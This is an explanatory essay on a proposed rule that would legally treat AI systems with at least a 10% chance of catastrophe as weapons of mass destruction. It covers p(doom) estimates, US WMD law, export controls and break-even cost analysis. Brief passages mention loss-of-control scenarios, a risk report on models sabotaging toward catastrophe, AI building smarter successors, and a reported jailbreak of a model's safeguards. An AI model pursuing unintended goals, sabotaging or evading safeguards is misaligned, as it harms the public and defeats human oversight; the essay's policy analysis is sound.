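# A 10% probability of catastrophe as the legal test for treating an AI system as a weapon of mass destruction

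## What the 10% rule would say and where the number comes from

The 10% rule is a proposed legal test that would treat an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) if it had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. WMD is the legal category that covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. The proposal combines warnings from people inside AI companies that their technology might kill everyone, often with a percentage attached, and comparisons between advanced AI and nuclear arms. Both were already in circulation in 2026. No known bill or treaty contains the rule, and it has no known author.

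The one-sentence version leaves most of the work undone. In full, the rule would run like this:

> The law treats system S as a weapon of mass destruction if, given safeguards G, S has at least a 10% probability of causing harm of size H or greater within time T.

In symbols, the rule is P(S causes harm ≥ H within T | G) ≥ 0.10, where the vertical bar means "given". The rule can't be applied until a legislator defines S, H, T and G, and the same AI system can meet the test under some definitions but not others.

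S could mean the model, which is the trained network itself, or the larger product that runs it. Computer scientist Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* describes AI agents as ordinary programs that ask a large language model what to do next and then do it. The same model can run inside a coding assistant with a long list of forbidden commands, or inside an agent with hacking tools, few constraints and several days without supervision. If S means the model, the WMD label applies to the coding assistant as well as the hacking agent. If S means the assembled agent, a company could supply the model, the tools and the control program separately, and perhaps no single part would reach 10%.

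H is the size of the harm, and published definitions of a catastrophe vary widely. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper, co-author of a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, counts an AI-enabled terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. He and his colleagues took those figures from some of the existing laws on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. At the other extreme, H is the death of all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, about 164 million times as many as 50.

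The rule's result depends on the period T. A constant risk of about 1% a year adds up to 10% over ten years but only about 4% over four, so a system could be a WMD under a ten-year rule and an ordinary product under a four-year one. Newspapers already blur the period. The summary of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* uses "this decade" where the article uses "within the next decade", a difference of about six years.

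G stands for the safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains once they are in place. A rule about inherent risk would catch far more systems. A rule about residual risk assumes that the safeguards stay in place, which is plausible for a model that runs only on its developer's servers but much less so for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that developers can make closed models very secure against misuse if they use every tool they have, but that open-weight models are hard to safeguard. Letting G decide has a precedent of sorts in a case reported by Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. The US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to take two models,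 Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline in June 2026, and Mythos later came back in limited form with more safeguards.

The rule would also need a definition of "cause", because it is unclear whether a model causes the deaths if a terrorist group designs a pathogen with its help. Much of the worry about biological weapons is that people will use AI this way, and a rule that covered only harm an AI system does on its own initiative would not address it.

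### Where the 10% comes from

Percentages of this kind predate the rule. AI researchers call them p(doom), informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term has no fixed definition of doom. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out, some people mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

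An older Gizmodo article cited a survey in which 36% of AI researchers felt that AI could cause a nuclear-level catastrophe. That figure is a share of respondents, though it is easy to misread as a probability. Each of those researchers might have put the chance at one in a thousand. A newer survey of 272 experts, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, did produce a probability. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised it as a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions.

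Individual experts have also given estimates. Press reports attribute a range of 10 to 20% to the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but they disagree about when he gave it and what it measures. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) dates the estimate to May 2023, when Hinton left Google, and describes it as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the same range as the chance of human extinction, and the other Axios explainer presents it as a more recent figure. Hinton seems to put little weight on the estimate, since he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is too vague for a court to apply as H.

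The number became a political matter in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most intellectual work. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

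Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the warnings might reflect marketing pressure, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*. Coxon at least had little to gain. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. The colleagues who stayed may still have had a financial motive, and neither sincerity nor popularity would make the figure accurate. Coxon's post passed 115 million views, but Lichtenberg sensibly points out that claims can spread through repetition, whether or not the evidence for them has improved.

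Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and his Democratic colleague Mark Kelly said Washington needed to "wake up". The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* also reported a Republican request for a special session of the House and new pressure on the two senators already drafting a federal AI bill. In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty. But President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons* reported that he later called the idea a "hoax".

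None of this produced the 10% rule. The closest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) likened its maximum sentence, 20 years in prison, to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But the sponsors define superintelligence by its capabilities and give no percentage. In the wording that appears in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, it is AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity".

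Among commentators, Newport comes closest to proposing this rule. He wrote that Anthropic's staff were claiming to build "a weapon of mass destruction that they likely can't prevent from accidentally deploying". But he proposed no numerical test, and he argues from the builders' own claims; he does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. The number, the label and the nuclear-style penalty were all public by late September 2026, but no named person is known to have combined them into this rule. An academic proposal may exist that the press has not covered.

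### What a "10% chance" is a chance of

People use "a 10% chance of catastrophe" for the risk from one particular system, the risk from all AI over some period, and one person's degree of belief. The rule needs a figure for one particular system, but Hubinger gave his personal degree of belief about all AI over ten years, including systems that nobody has built. He was fairly clear about this, writing on the same platform that "the risk from present models is low", as Manx Radio reported, and that he worried about AI using its own abilities to build smarter successors.

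The two statements are compatible. In 2025 Hubinger was an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which examined the models Anthropic had deployed as of that summer. The report rated the risk that those models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to The AZB, Anthropic's report of August 2026 still rated such risks low, but with less confidence than before. Going by his own words, Hubinger would not have applied the 10% figure that set off the debate to any model then in use.

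A forecast for the whole field can exceed 10% even if no single system meets the legal test. Suppose developers release 100 systems over the next decade, each with an independent 0.105% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 10%, though each system is far below the threshold.

A field-wide forecast below 10% puts every existing system below the threshold, provided that H, T and the assumed safeguards are the same, because the chance that some AI system causes a given harm cannot be smaller than the chance that a particular one does. The same does not hold for future systems. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence within the decade, and a 20% chance of extinction if someone does. Her forecast for the field would be 6%, but once the machine existed, her forecast for that machine would be 20%, twice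 the threshold. A regulator therefore needs evidence about the specific system it has to classify.

On the frequency view, a probability is how often something happens in a long run of similar cases. Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, contrasts a 10% chance of human extinction by AI with a 10% chance of rain, for which people may not bother to carry an umbrella. His point is about the stakes, but only the rain forecast can be checked against a long run of cases. A weather service can look back at all the days for which it forecast 10% and see whether it rained on about one in ten.

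On the other view, a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability is as willing to bet on it as on drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. A person can hold such a belief without a long run of cases, even about something that will happen once or never. But people's beliefs differ, which is a problem for a law. Axios lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that Hubinger's figure is not Anthropic's official view. His figure, ">10%", is also only a minimum, so 11% and 60% would both satisfy it. A workable rule would have to specify whose estimate counts and how that person should arrive at it.

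### Probability and expected harm

A probability threshold triggers a legal consequence when the chance of a stated harm reaches a set level, regardless of how far the harm exceeds the minimum. An expected-harm threshold would instead use the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A system with a 10% chance of killing 1 million people has an expected harm of 100,000 deaths, and a system with a 0.0012% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people has almost the same expected harm. An expected-harm threshold would treat the two systems alike, but the 10% rule would cover only the first.

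The cases below set H at more than 50 deaths and assume that each system threatens only the harm in its row.

| Possible harm | Probability | Expected deaths | WMD under the 10% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 deaths | 10% | 6 | Yes |
| 1 million deaths | 10% | 100,000 | Yes |
| 8.2 billion deaths | 0.0012% | about 100,000 | No |
| 8.2 billion deaths | 9% | 738 million | No |

The results in the top and bottom rows are hard to defend together. A legislator could remove the top one by raising H, but a 9% chance of extinction would still fall outside the class. Expected harm has its own problem, because once extinction enters the calculation, almost any sacrifice looks acceptable to avoid it. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, an essay in Homeland Security Newswire, makes this objection. The severity of an outcome is not evidence that it is likely, and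 a fixed probability threshold at least forces someone to argue about likelihood.

There are three positions on the 10% rule. The first keeps the line at 10%. The second sets it far lower because, as Axios put it, almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The third drops probability from the legal test and defines dangerous AI by capability and purpose. Sanders and Casar have moved partway toward this third position, and AI developers commonly use capability thresholds, which trigger precautions when a system can do a specified dangerous thing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes these thresholds as a proxy for risk.

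Which position looks best depends on three disputes. The first is whether a statute should attach such a heavy consequence to a probability at all. The second is whether anyone can estimate this particular probability well enough. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, is openly sceptical of seemingly precise claims of catastrophic risk. The third is how easily a company or its rivals could influence the estimate. If the estimate decides whether the company's product is legally a weapon, the company has every reason to want 9%, and its rivals may prefer 11%.

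## What the law calls a weapon of mass destruction, and what the label brings

The 10% rule would add AI systems to a legal category that governments have been defining since the 1940s. None of the main definitions depends on how likely anyone is to use the weapon.

The best-known definition dates from August 1948, when the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments listed the weapons outside its remit: atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with comparable destructive effects. The clause on future weapons is the obvious basis for including AI. New types of WMD have been on the UN's disarmament agenda since the 1970s, but diplomats have never agreed to add one to the list.

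US law has several definitions of a weapon of mass destruction. The federal criminal code makes it an offence to use one (18 U.S.C. § 2332a) and defines the term to cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as well as any "destructive device". Another section defines that phrase to include bombs, grenades and mines, so a single hand grenade qualifies under federal criminal law.

Congress wrote a narrower definition for the programmes that defend the country against WMD. Section 2302 of Title 50, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), covers a weapon or device that "is intended, or has the capability" to kill or seriously injure a significant number of people through chemicals, disease or radiation. This definition excludes grenades. A device can qualify on capability alone, whatever its maker intended.

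The Defense Department has its own definition of a WMD, which Franklin (2019) quotes from the department's dictionary in *The Interagency’s “WMD” Terminology Problem*. The definition excludes the means of delivery if it is separable from the weapon, so the warhead counts as a WMD but the missile carrying it does not.

| Definition | Kinds of weapon | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| UN formula, 1948 | Atomic, radioactive, lethal chemical and biological, and future weapons | Future weapons must have comparable destructive effects |
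| 18 U.S.C. 2332a | Chemical, biological, radiological, and explosive devices | Design or intent for chemical weapons, design for radiological ones |
| 50 U.S.C. 2302 | Chemical, disease and radiation | Intent or capability to kill or seriously injure a significant number of people |
| US Defense Department | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Capable of a high order of destruction or mass casualties |

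Seth Carus, a specialist in weapons of mass destruction, found 20 definitions of the term in use across the US government, according to the national security website War on the Rocks. The Defense and State departments use a fixed list of chemical and biological agents, plus nuclear weapons. The FBI counts any chemical or biological substance used to harm people, as well as high explosives.

A nuclear warhead in a guarded bunker is a WMD under all four definitions in the table, even if nobody ever fires it. Applying the 10% rule to warheads could exclude it. Leaving aside accidents and theft, if the chance of a nuclear war over the next decade were 5%, no single warhead could have more than a 5% chance of killing anyone, so none would be a WMD under the rule.

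Unlike the warhead, an AI system could also gain or lose its WMD status depending on who controls it. Suppose a developer's best estimate of the probability of catastrophe from a system is 4%, and then someone steals the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The estimate might rise to 12%, and the system would become a WMD without being altered. That may be sensible, since theft does change the danger, but a company could find it hard to know from one month to the next whether it was breaking the law.

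### Whether an AI system fits

If a terrorist group designs a pathogen with a chatbot's help, the pathogen is a biological weapon under every definition above. The definitions don't cover the means of making it, which include the chatbot, the laboratory equipment and the textbooks. (Title 18 does mention chemical precursors, but only as something a weapon releases.) A separate federal law makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a WMD if the teacher intends an attack or knows that the learner is planning one. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant to millions of people has no such intent and usually no such knowledge.

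In a cyberattack the AI system is closer to being the weapon itself, because hackers who direct an agent at a power grid need nothing else to do the damage. The US definitions would still exclude the agent, since it isn't an explosive and releases no chemical, germ or radiation. The UN's clause on future weapons fits better, if the agent could do harm on the scale of the weapons already listed. A prosecutor might also try Title 18 if the hackers used the agent to open the valves of a chemical plant, since they would then have intended to kill people with toxic chemicals. But the agent would count as a weapon only because of the hackers' intention, and would still be ordinary software when other people used it.

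Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not want and people die as a result, is harder to fit because nobody is attacking anyone. The nearest comparison is probably a nuclear reactor, which can kill many people with radiation, but which its builders designed to make electricity and governments license as a dangerous facility. Read literally, the words "device" and "capability" in Title 50 might cover both a reactor and an uncontrolled AI system able to spread a disease. The same system would fall outside the definition if it killed as many people by wrecking the food supply, because Congress did not list that way of causing deaths.

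Courts look for hostile intent in people and companies. If an AI system had hostile goals but its owner did not, a prosecutor would have no hostile intent to prove.

A regulator couldn't reach the 10% rule by interpreting the existing definitions broadly. A legislature would have to declare that an AI system counts as a WMD, even though most people would not call it a weapon. This is less strange than it sounds, because American officials have already put unexpected things in the category.

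### How far the label has stretched

Federal prosecutors bring WMD charges over ordinary explosives. In 2015 a jury convicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev of using weapons of mass destruction at the Boston Marathon, where he and his brother had set off two pressure-cooker bombs that killed three people and injured more than 260. Those bombs were far less destructive than the atomic bomb the UN commission had in mind.

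In December 2025 President Trump designated illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and its core precursor chemicals as weapons of mass destruction. The stated grounds in his executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), are that two milligrams can kill, that hundreds of thousands of Americans have died of overdoses, and that an organised enemy might use the drug in a large terrorist attack. The order gives no probability for such an attack. It covers fentanyl only when someone makes, sells or holds it in breach of the drug laws, so fentanyl lawfully stocked as a medicine in a hospital pharmacy is excluded.

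The order did less than its title suggests, because a president can't rewrite a criminal statute and officials have to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". Under Title 18, a chemical weapon must still be designed or intended to kill or seriously injure, and drug dealers don't normally intend to do either to their customers.

In practice, the label changed what officials do. Trump told the attorney general to pursue trafficking cases and longer sentences, the State and Treasury departments to go after traffickers' assets, and Homeland Security to use intelligence on WMD threats to find smuggling networks. The secretary of war and the attorney general also had to decide whether the threat justified lending military resources to the Justice Department under a law that Congress wrote for WMD emergencies.

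Critics worried most about that last instruction. *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) warns that the order could lead to militarised law enforcement and abusive military action. *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Beck, 2025) notes that the order came during a controversy over US military strikes on Venezuelan boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs.

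A president could probably label an AI system a weapon of mass destruction without a probability test or a vote in Congress. The label would redirect agencies and perhaps money, but it wouldn't make it a crime for the company to own the model.

### What the label would change

"Treat it as a WMD" could mean several different things, because the consequences come from separate laws.

Section 2332a punishes people who use a WMD or who threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. If Congress only added AI systems to its definition, a developer could keep training and selling a system with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, as long as nobody tried to use it as a weapon. The change would do almost nothing about the loss-of-control scenario that Hubinger and Coxon were discussing.

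Laws against possession would restrict developers much more, because they apply even if nobody uses the weapon. Section 2332h of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it illegal to knowingly produce, acquire, transfer, receive, possess, import or export a weapon designed to release dangerous radiation. Other federal laws impose similar bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with exceptions for the government and people acting on its authority. Under a similar law for AI, a developer would be committing a crime as soon as it knew that its system had reached a 10% probability of catastrophe, and customers who held copies might be too.

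A developer can't fully test a system before training ends, so a developer that then found an 11% probability of catastrophe would already possess a WMD. The law would need a grace period in which the company could report the system and then hand it over or delete it. The word "knowingly" is also a problem, because it would reward a company for not finding out the probability.

Export control is less absolute, since a company can apply for a licence. US rules depend mainly on what the buyer plans to do with the export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports of goods and technology for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities. An ordinary pump may need a licence if it is going to a weapons programme, and an exporter who is aware of a "high probability" of this is considered to know it. If an AI system were itself legally a WMD, the buyer's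 plans would matter less, and the developer would probably need a licence for every foreign customer.

An American law that called an AI system a weapon of mass destruction would place no duty on other countries. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to stop non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing or using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it has no clause for future weapons. If the Council extended it to AI, the effect on private companies, which build most of the leading AI systems, would be drastic. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity acting without the lawful authority of a state, so a company whose system exceeded the 10% threshold would have to get a government's authority for the work or stop.

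The label also doesn't settle who should end up with the weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states that have nuclear weapons and commits its other members not to acquire them. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons require all their members to destroy what they have. A government that followed the nuclear model would take custody of a dangerous AI system or leave it with a contractor under guard. If it followed the chemical model, it would delete the system. Deletion ends the risk from that system if no other copies exist, while custody leaves the risk in place and gives the system a new owner who may well want to use it.

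### AI policies modelled on weapons control

In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a firm commissioned by the US State Department, warned of "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" risks from advanced AI. Roughly, the first phrase describes a system that could do the damage itself, and the second describes one that would help somebody build a weapon. The firm proposed legal limits based on the computing power used in training, which a regulator can measure without estimating how likely a system is to kill people.

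*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) borrows more from arms control. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that rival states have a common interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists, much as Washington and Moscow both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. (Between the rivals themselves they expect deterrence, with each state threatening to sabotage any other that tries to dominate through AI.)

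The non-proliferation plan covers chips, weights and users. Governments would track advanced AI chips roughly as they track fissile material, by licensing sales and checking that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. Developers would protect their models' weights against theft, build in safeguards against dangerous requests, and check who their customers were before allowing the riskiest uses.

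The comparison with uranium works better for chips than for weights. Enriched uranium is hard to make, and the best chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. A thief can copy a model's weights and then make unlimited further copies, while the owner keeps the original, which isn't true of stolen uranium. The plan would also let a government control chips without anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe, even before a developer had decided what to train on them. The 10% rule can apply to a system only after someone has assessed it.

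### The June 2026 export restriction

The US government came closest to treating particular AI systems as weapons in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice.

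The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Before the letter's text was public, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that the Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip companies whose customers may be involved in WMD work. Readers could reasonably have guessed that this letter rested on WMD rules too.

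Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out its two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which restricts exports for military intelligence use in China, Russia, Venezuela and several other countries. Congress treats military intelligence use separately from WMD. The background section of the Federal Register's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) lists the two as different grounds for controlling what Americans may do.

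Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That worry fits the regulation much better than the order's reach does. The order turned a rule about certain countries into a licence requirement for all foreigners everywhere, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

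The regulation allows such a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion, but it does not define "unacceptable" or give a percentage. As far as anyone outside the government knows, the order followed a report that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that the method had turned up only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

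Anthropic had a product to defend, but four members of the House, two from each party, wanted to know much the same thing. In a letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what criteria he would use to lift the order. Supporters of the 10% rule can fairly cite this episode. The government took away a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people, without ever saying publicly how much risk was too much. A numerical threshold would at least have given the company a specific standard to dispute.

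Lawyers mostly argued about the more basic question of whether using a chatbot is an export at all. A foreign customer types a question and gets an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau doesn't already have it.

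The government's best reply is probably that giving a rival enough access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because the rival could send it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, took the question to court on 23 June.

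In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols and standards but gave no details. Another letter on 30 June ended the restriction on both models after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

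Commerce can impose and lift a licence requirement this quickly. It could not easily have done the same with a WMD designation backed by a possession crime, and there would have been no list of trusted partners unless Congress had written an exception for them. But because the requirement changed so quickly, the companies and the courts learned very little about which models need a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know in advance whether a model needs one.

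When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule in November 2026, it targeted chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of what the chips can do. An exporter can calculate this from the specifications and number of chips. The rule also formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had extended export controls to model weights.

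## The case for a 10% threshold

The case for the 10% rule starts from the claim that a one-in-ten chance of mass death is intolerable, no matter who creates it or why. The rule has no known author, so the best arguments for it come from people who want something similar, usually a halt to superintelligence development.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the argument most directly. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, but they argue that even a 10% chance would justify a worldwide halt. They think it would be inconsistent to tolerate that risk when governments routinely take strict precautions against dangers, such as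 nuclear accidents, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

The proposed agreement differs greatly from the 10% rule. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used in training, and would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The halt could last for decades. Inspectors would not estimate the probability that a particular system causes a catastrophe, and the agreement would not legally classify any system as a weapon of mass destruction. Its proponents give the 10% probability as their reason for acting, but they apply it to the whole field of AI.

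Their argument also doesn't fully justify the 10% rule, because it shows that 10% is too much but not that 9% is acceptable. The comparison with much smaller risks suggests a much lower line. A supporter of the rule can answer that a high line is easier to agree on, since people who disagree about whether one in 10,000 is tolerable can still agree that one in ten is too high. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. Most passengers would reject that risk without a cost-benefit analysis.

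### Danger without a hostile purpose

Most people who build advanced AI want to sell a useful product. Supporters of the rule say this should affect how much we blame them, but not whether the law controls what they have built. Suppose one developer builds a system for an army and another builds one for drug companies, and each system has a 12% chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 120,000 in both cases. A court might reasonably punish the first developer more harshly, but the people at risk need the same protection from both systems.

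Senator Sanders makes this argument in simpler terms. In CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons*, he defended the prison sentence in his planned ban by saying that anyone developing AI "that could threaten humanity" should be punished, just like someone developing a nuclear weapon. In December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, he complained that unsafe toys would face immediate scrutiny and officials could close a restaurant serving contaminated food, while no comparable protections apply to AI companies.

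A regulator can take a dangerous toy off the shelves without showing that the manufacturer wanted to hurt children, and an AI system could be restricted on the same basis. But product safety law doesn't explain why the system should be classed as a weapon of mass destruction. The best explanation is probably scale. Officials usually learn that a toy is dangerous after it has hurt a few children, and they can then recall it. An AI system that could kill millions might do so in its first accident, so the controls have to come earlier and be much stricter. Laws against possessing nuclear and biological weapons already work that way.

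### Fixing the number in advance

A government that waits until a dangerous system exists will have to decide under heavy pressure. According to Axios, Anthropic was weeks away from a share listing that could value it at $2 trillion when Hubinger gave his estimate. That same month, Common Dreams reported, President Trump told the UN that "we will only encourage superintelligence". An official who wanted to stop a profitable system would have to argue about how much risk is too much while investors, customers and the White House pushed the other way. If the statute already set a number, the official would only have to argue about whether the system had reached it.

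Voluntary restraint is a weaker protection than a legal test. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they slowed development over safety concerns, but Axios notes that work resumed once they had added safeguards. The safeguards may have been good enough, but the companies judged that themselves. In SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones warns that if the entrepreneurs who design AI are unusually tolerant of risk, they may take gambles that an average person would refuse.

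A fixed number also protects the decision from later changes in how officials count harm. For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put a dollar value on the lives that cleaner air saves. In January 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*, the EPA stopped doing this for fine particles and ozone and counted only companies' costs of meeting the standards. If an agency did the same with AI, it would count the deaths as worth nothing, and no probability of catastrophe would justify a restriction.

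Congress could still repeal the 10% threshold, but its members would have to vote publicly to accept a higher chance of catastrophe. Timing is a bigger problem, because the rule can't be applied until there is a system to assess. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, that would be too late. They want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and because after training a government would also have to control how people run the system.

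### The break-even probability

"Intolerable" is a moral judgement. Economists would ask, more narrowly, how likely a catastrophe has to be before a restriction prevents more harm than it causes.

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss if it happens. Let e be the share of the risk that classifying the system as a WMD removes, and C the cost of classification, including the benefits people lose because they can't use the system.

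Without classification, the expected loss is p × L. With classification, the remaining expected loss is (1 − e) × p × L, and society also pays C. Classification is worthwhile if

> p × L > (1 − e) × p × L + C

which simplifies to p × e × L > C. As long as e is positive, dividing both sides by e × L gives the break-even probability, p*:

> p* = C / (e × L)

Restricting an AI system does more good than harm when the probability of catastrophe is above a break-even value, p*. A larger loss lowers p*, while a higher cost or a less effective restriction raises it. Judges similarly use the Hand formula in negligence cases to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

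*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines L in its version of the probability–loss formula as the average loss across all the catastrophes that count, so L can be much larger than H, the minimum harm in the legal test.

US agencies use the value of a statistical life to put deaths and costs in the same units. The EPA explains it with the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to reduce their chance of dying in the next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The current figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million.

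The table below uses that value and assumes that classifying a system costs $0.5 trillion and removes a fifth of the risk. Both assumptions are illustrative. L includes only deaths.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Loss (L) | Break-even probability (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1.42 trillion | None (the formula gives 176%) |
| 1 million | $14.2 trillion | 17.6% |
| 1.76 million | $25 trillion | 10% |
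| 10 million | $142 trillion | 1.8% |
| 100 million | $1,420 trillion | 0.18% |
| 8.2 billion | $116,000 trillion | 0.002% |

A 10% threshold is therefore right only for a catastrophe that would kill about 1.76 million people. It is too strict for smaller catastrophes and too lax for larger ones. If a catastrophe would kill fewer than about 176,000 people, the restriction would cost more than it saved even if the catastrophe were certain. For one that would kill 100 million, the rule would still allow a system whose risk was 50 times the break-even level.

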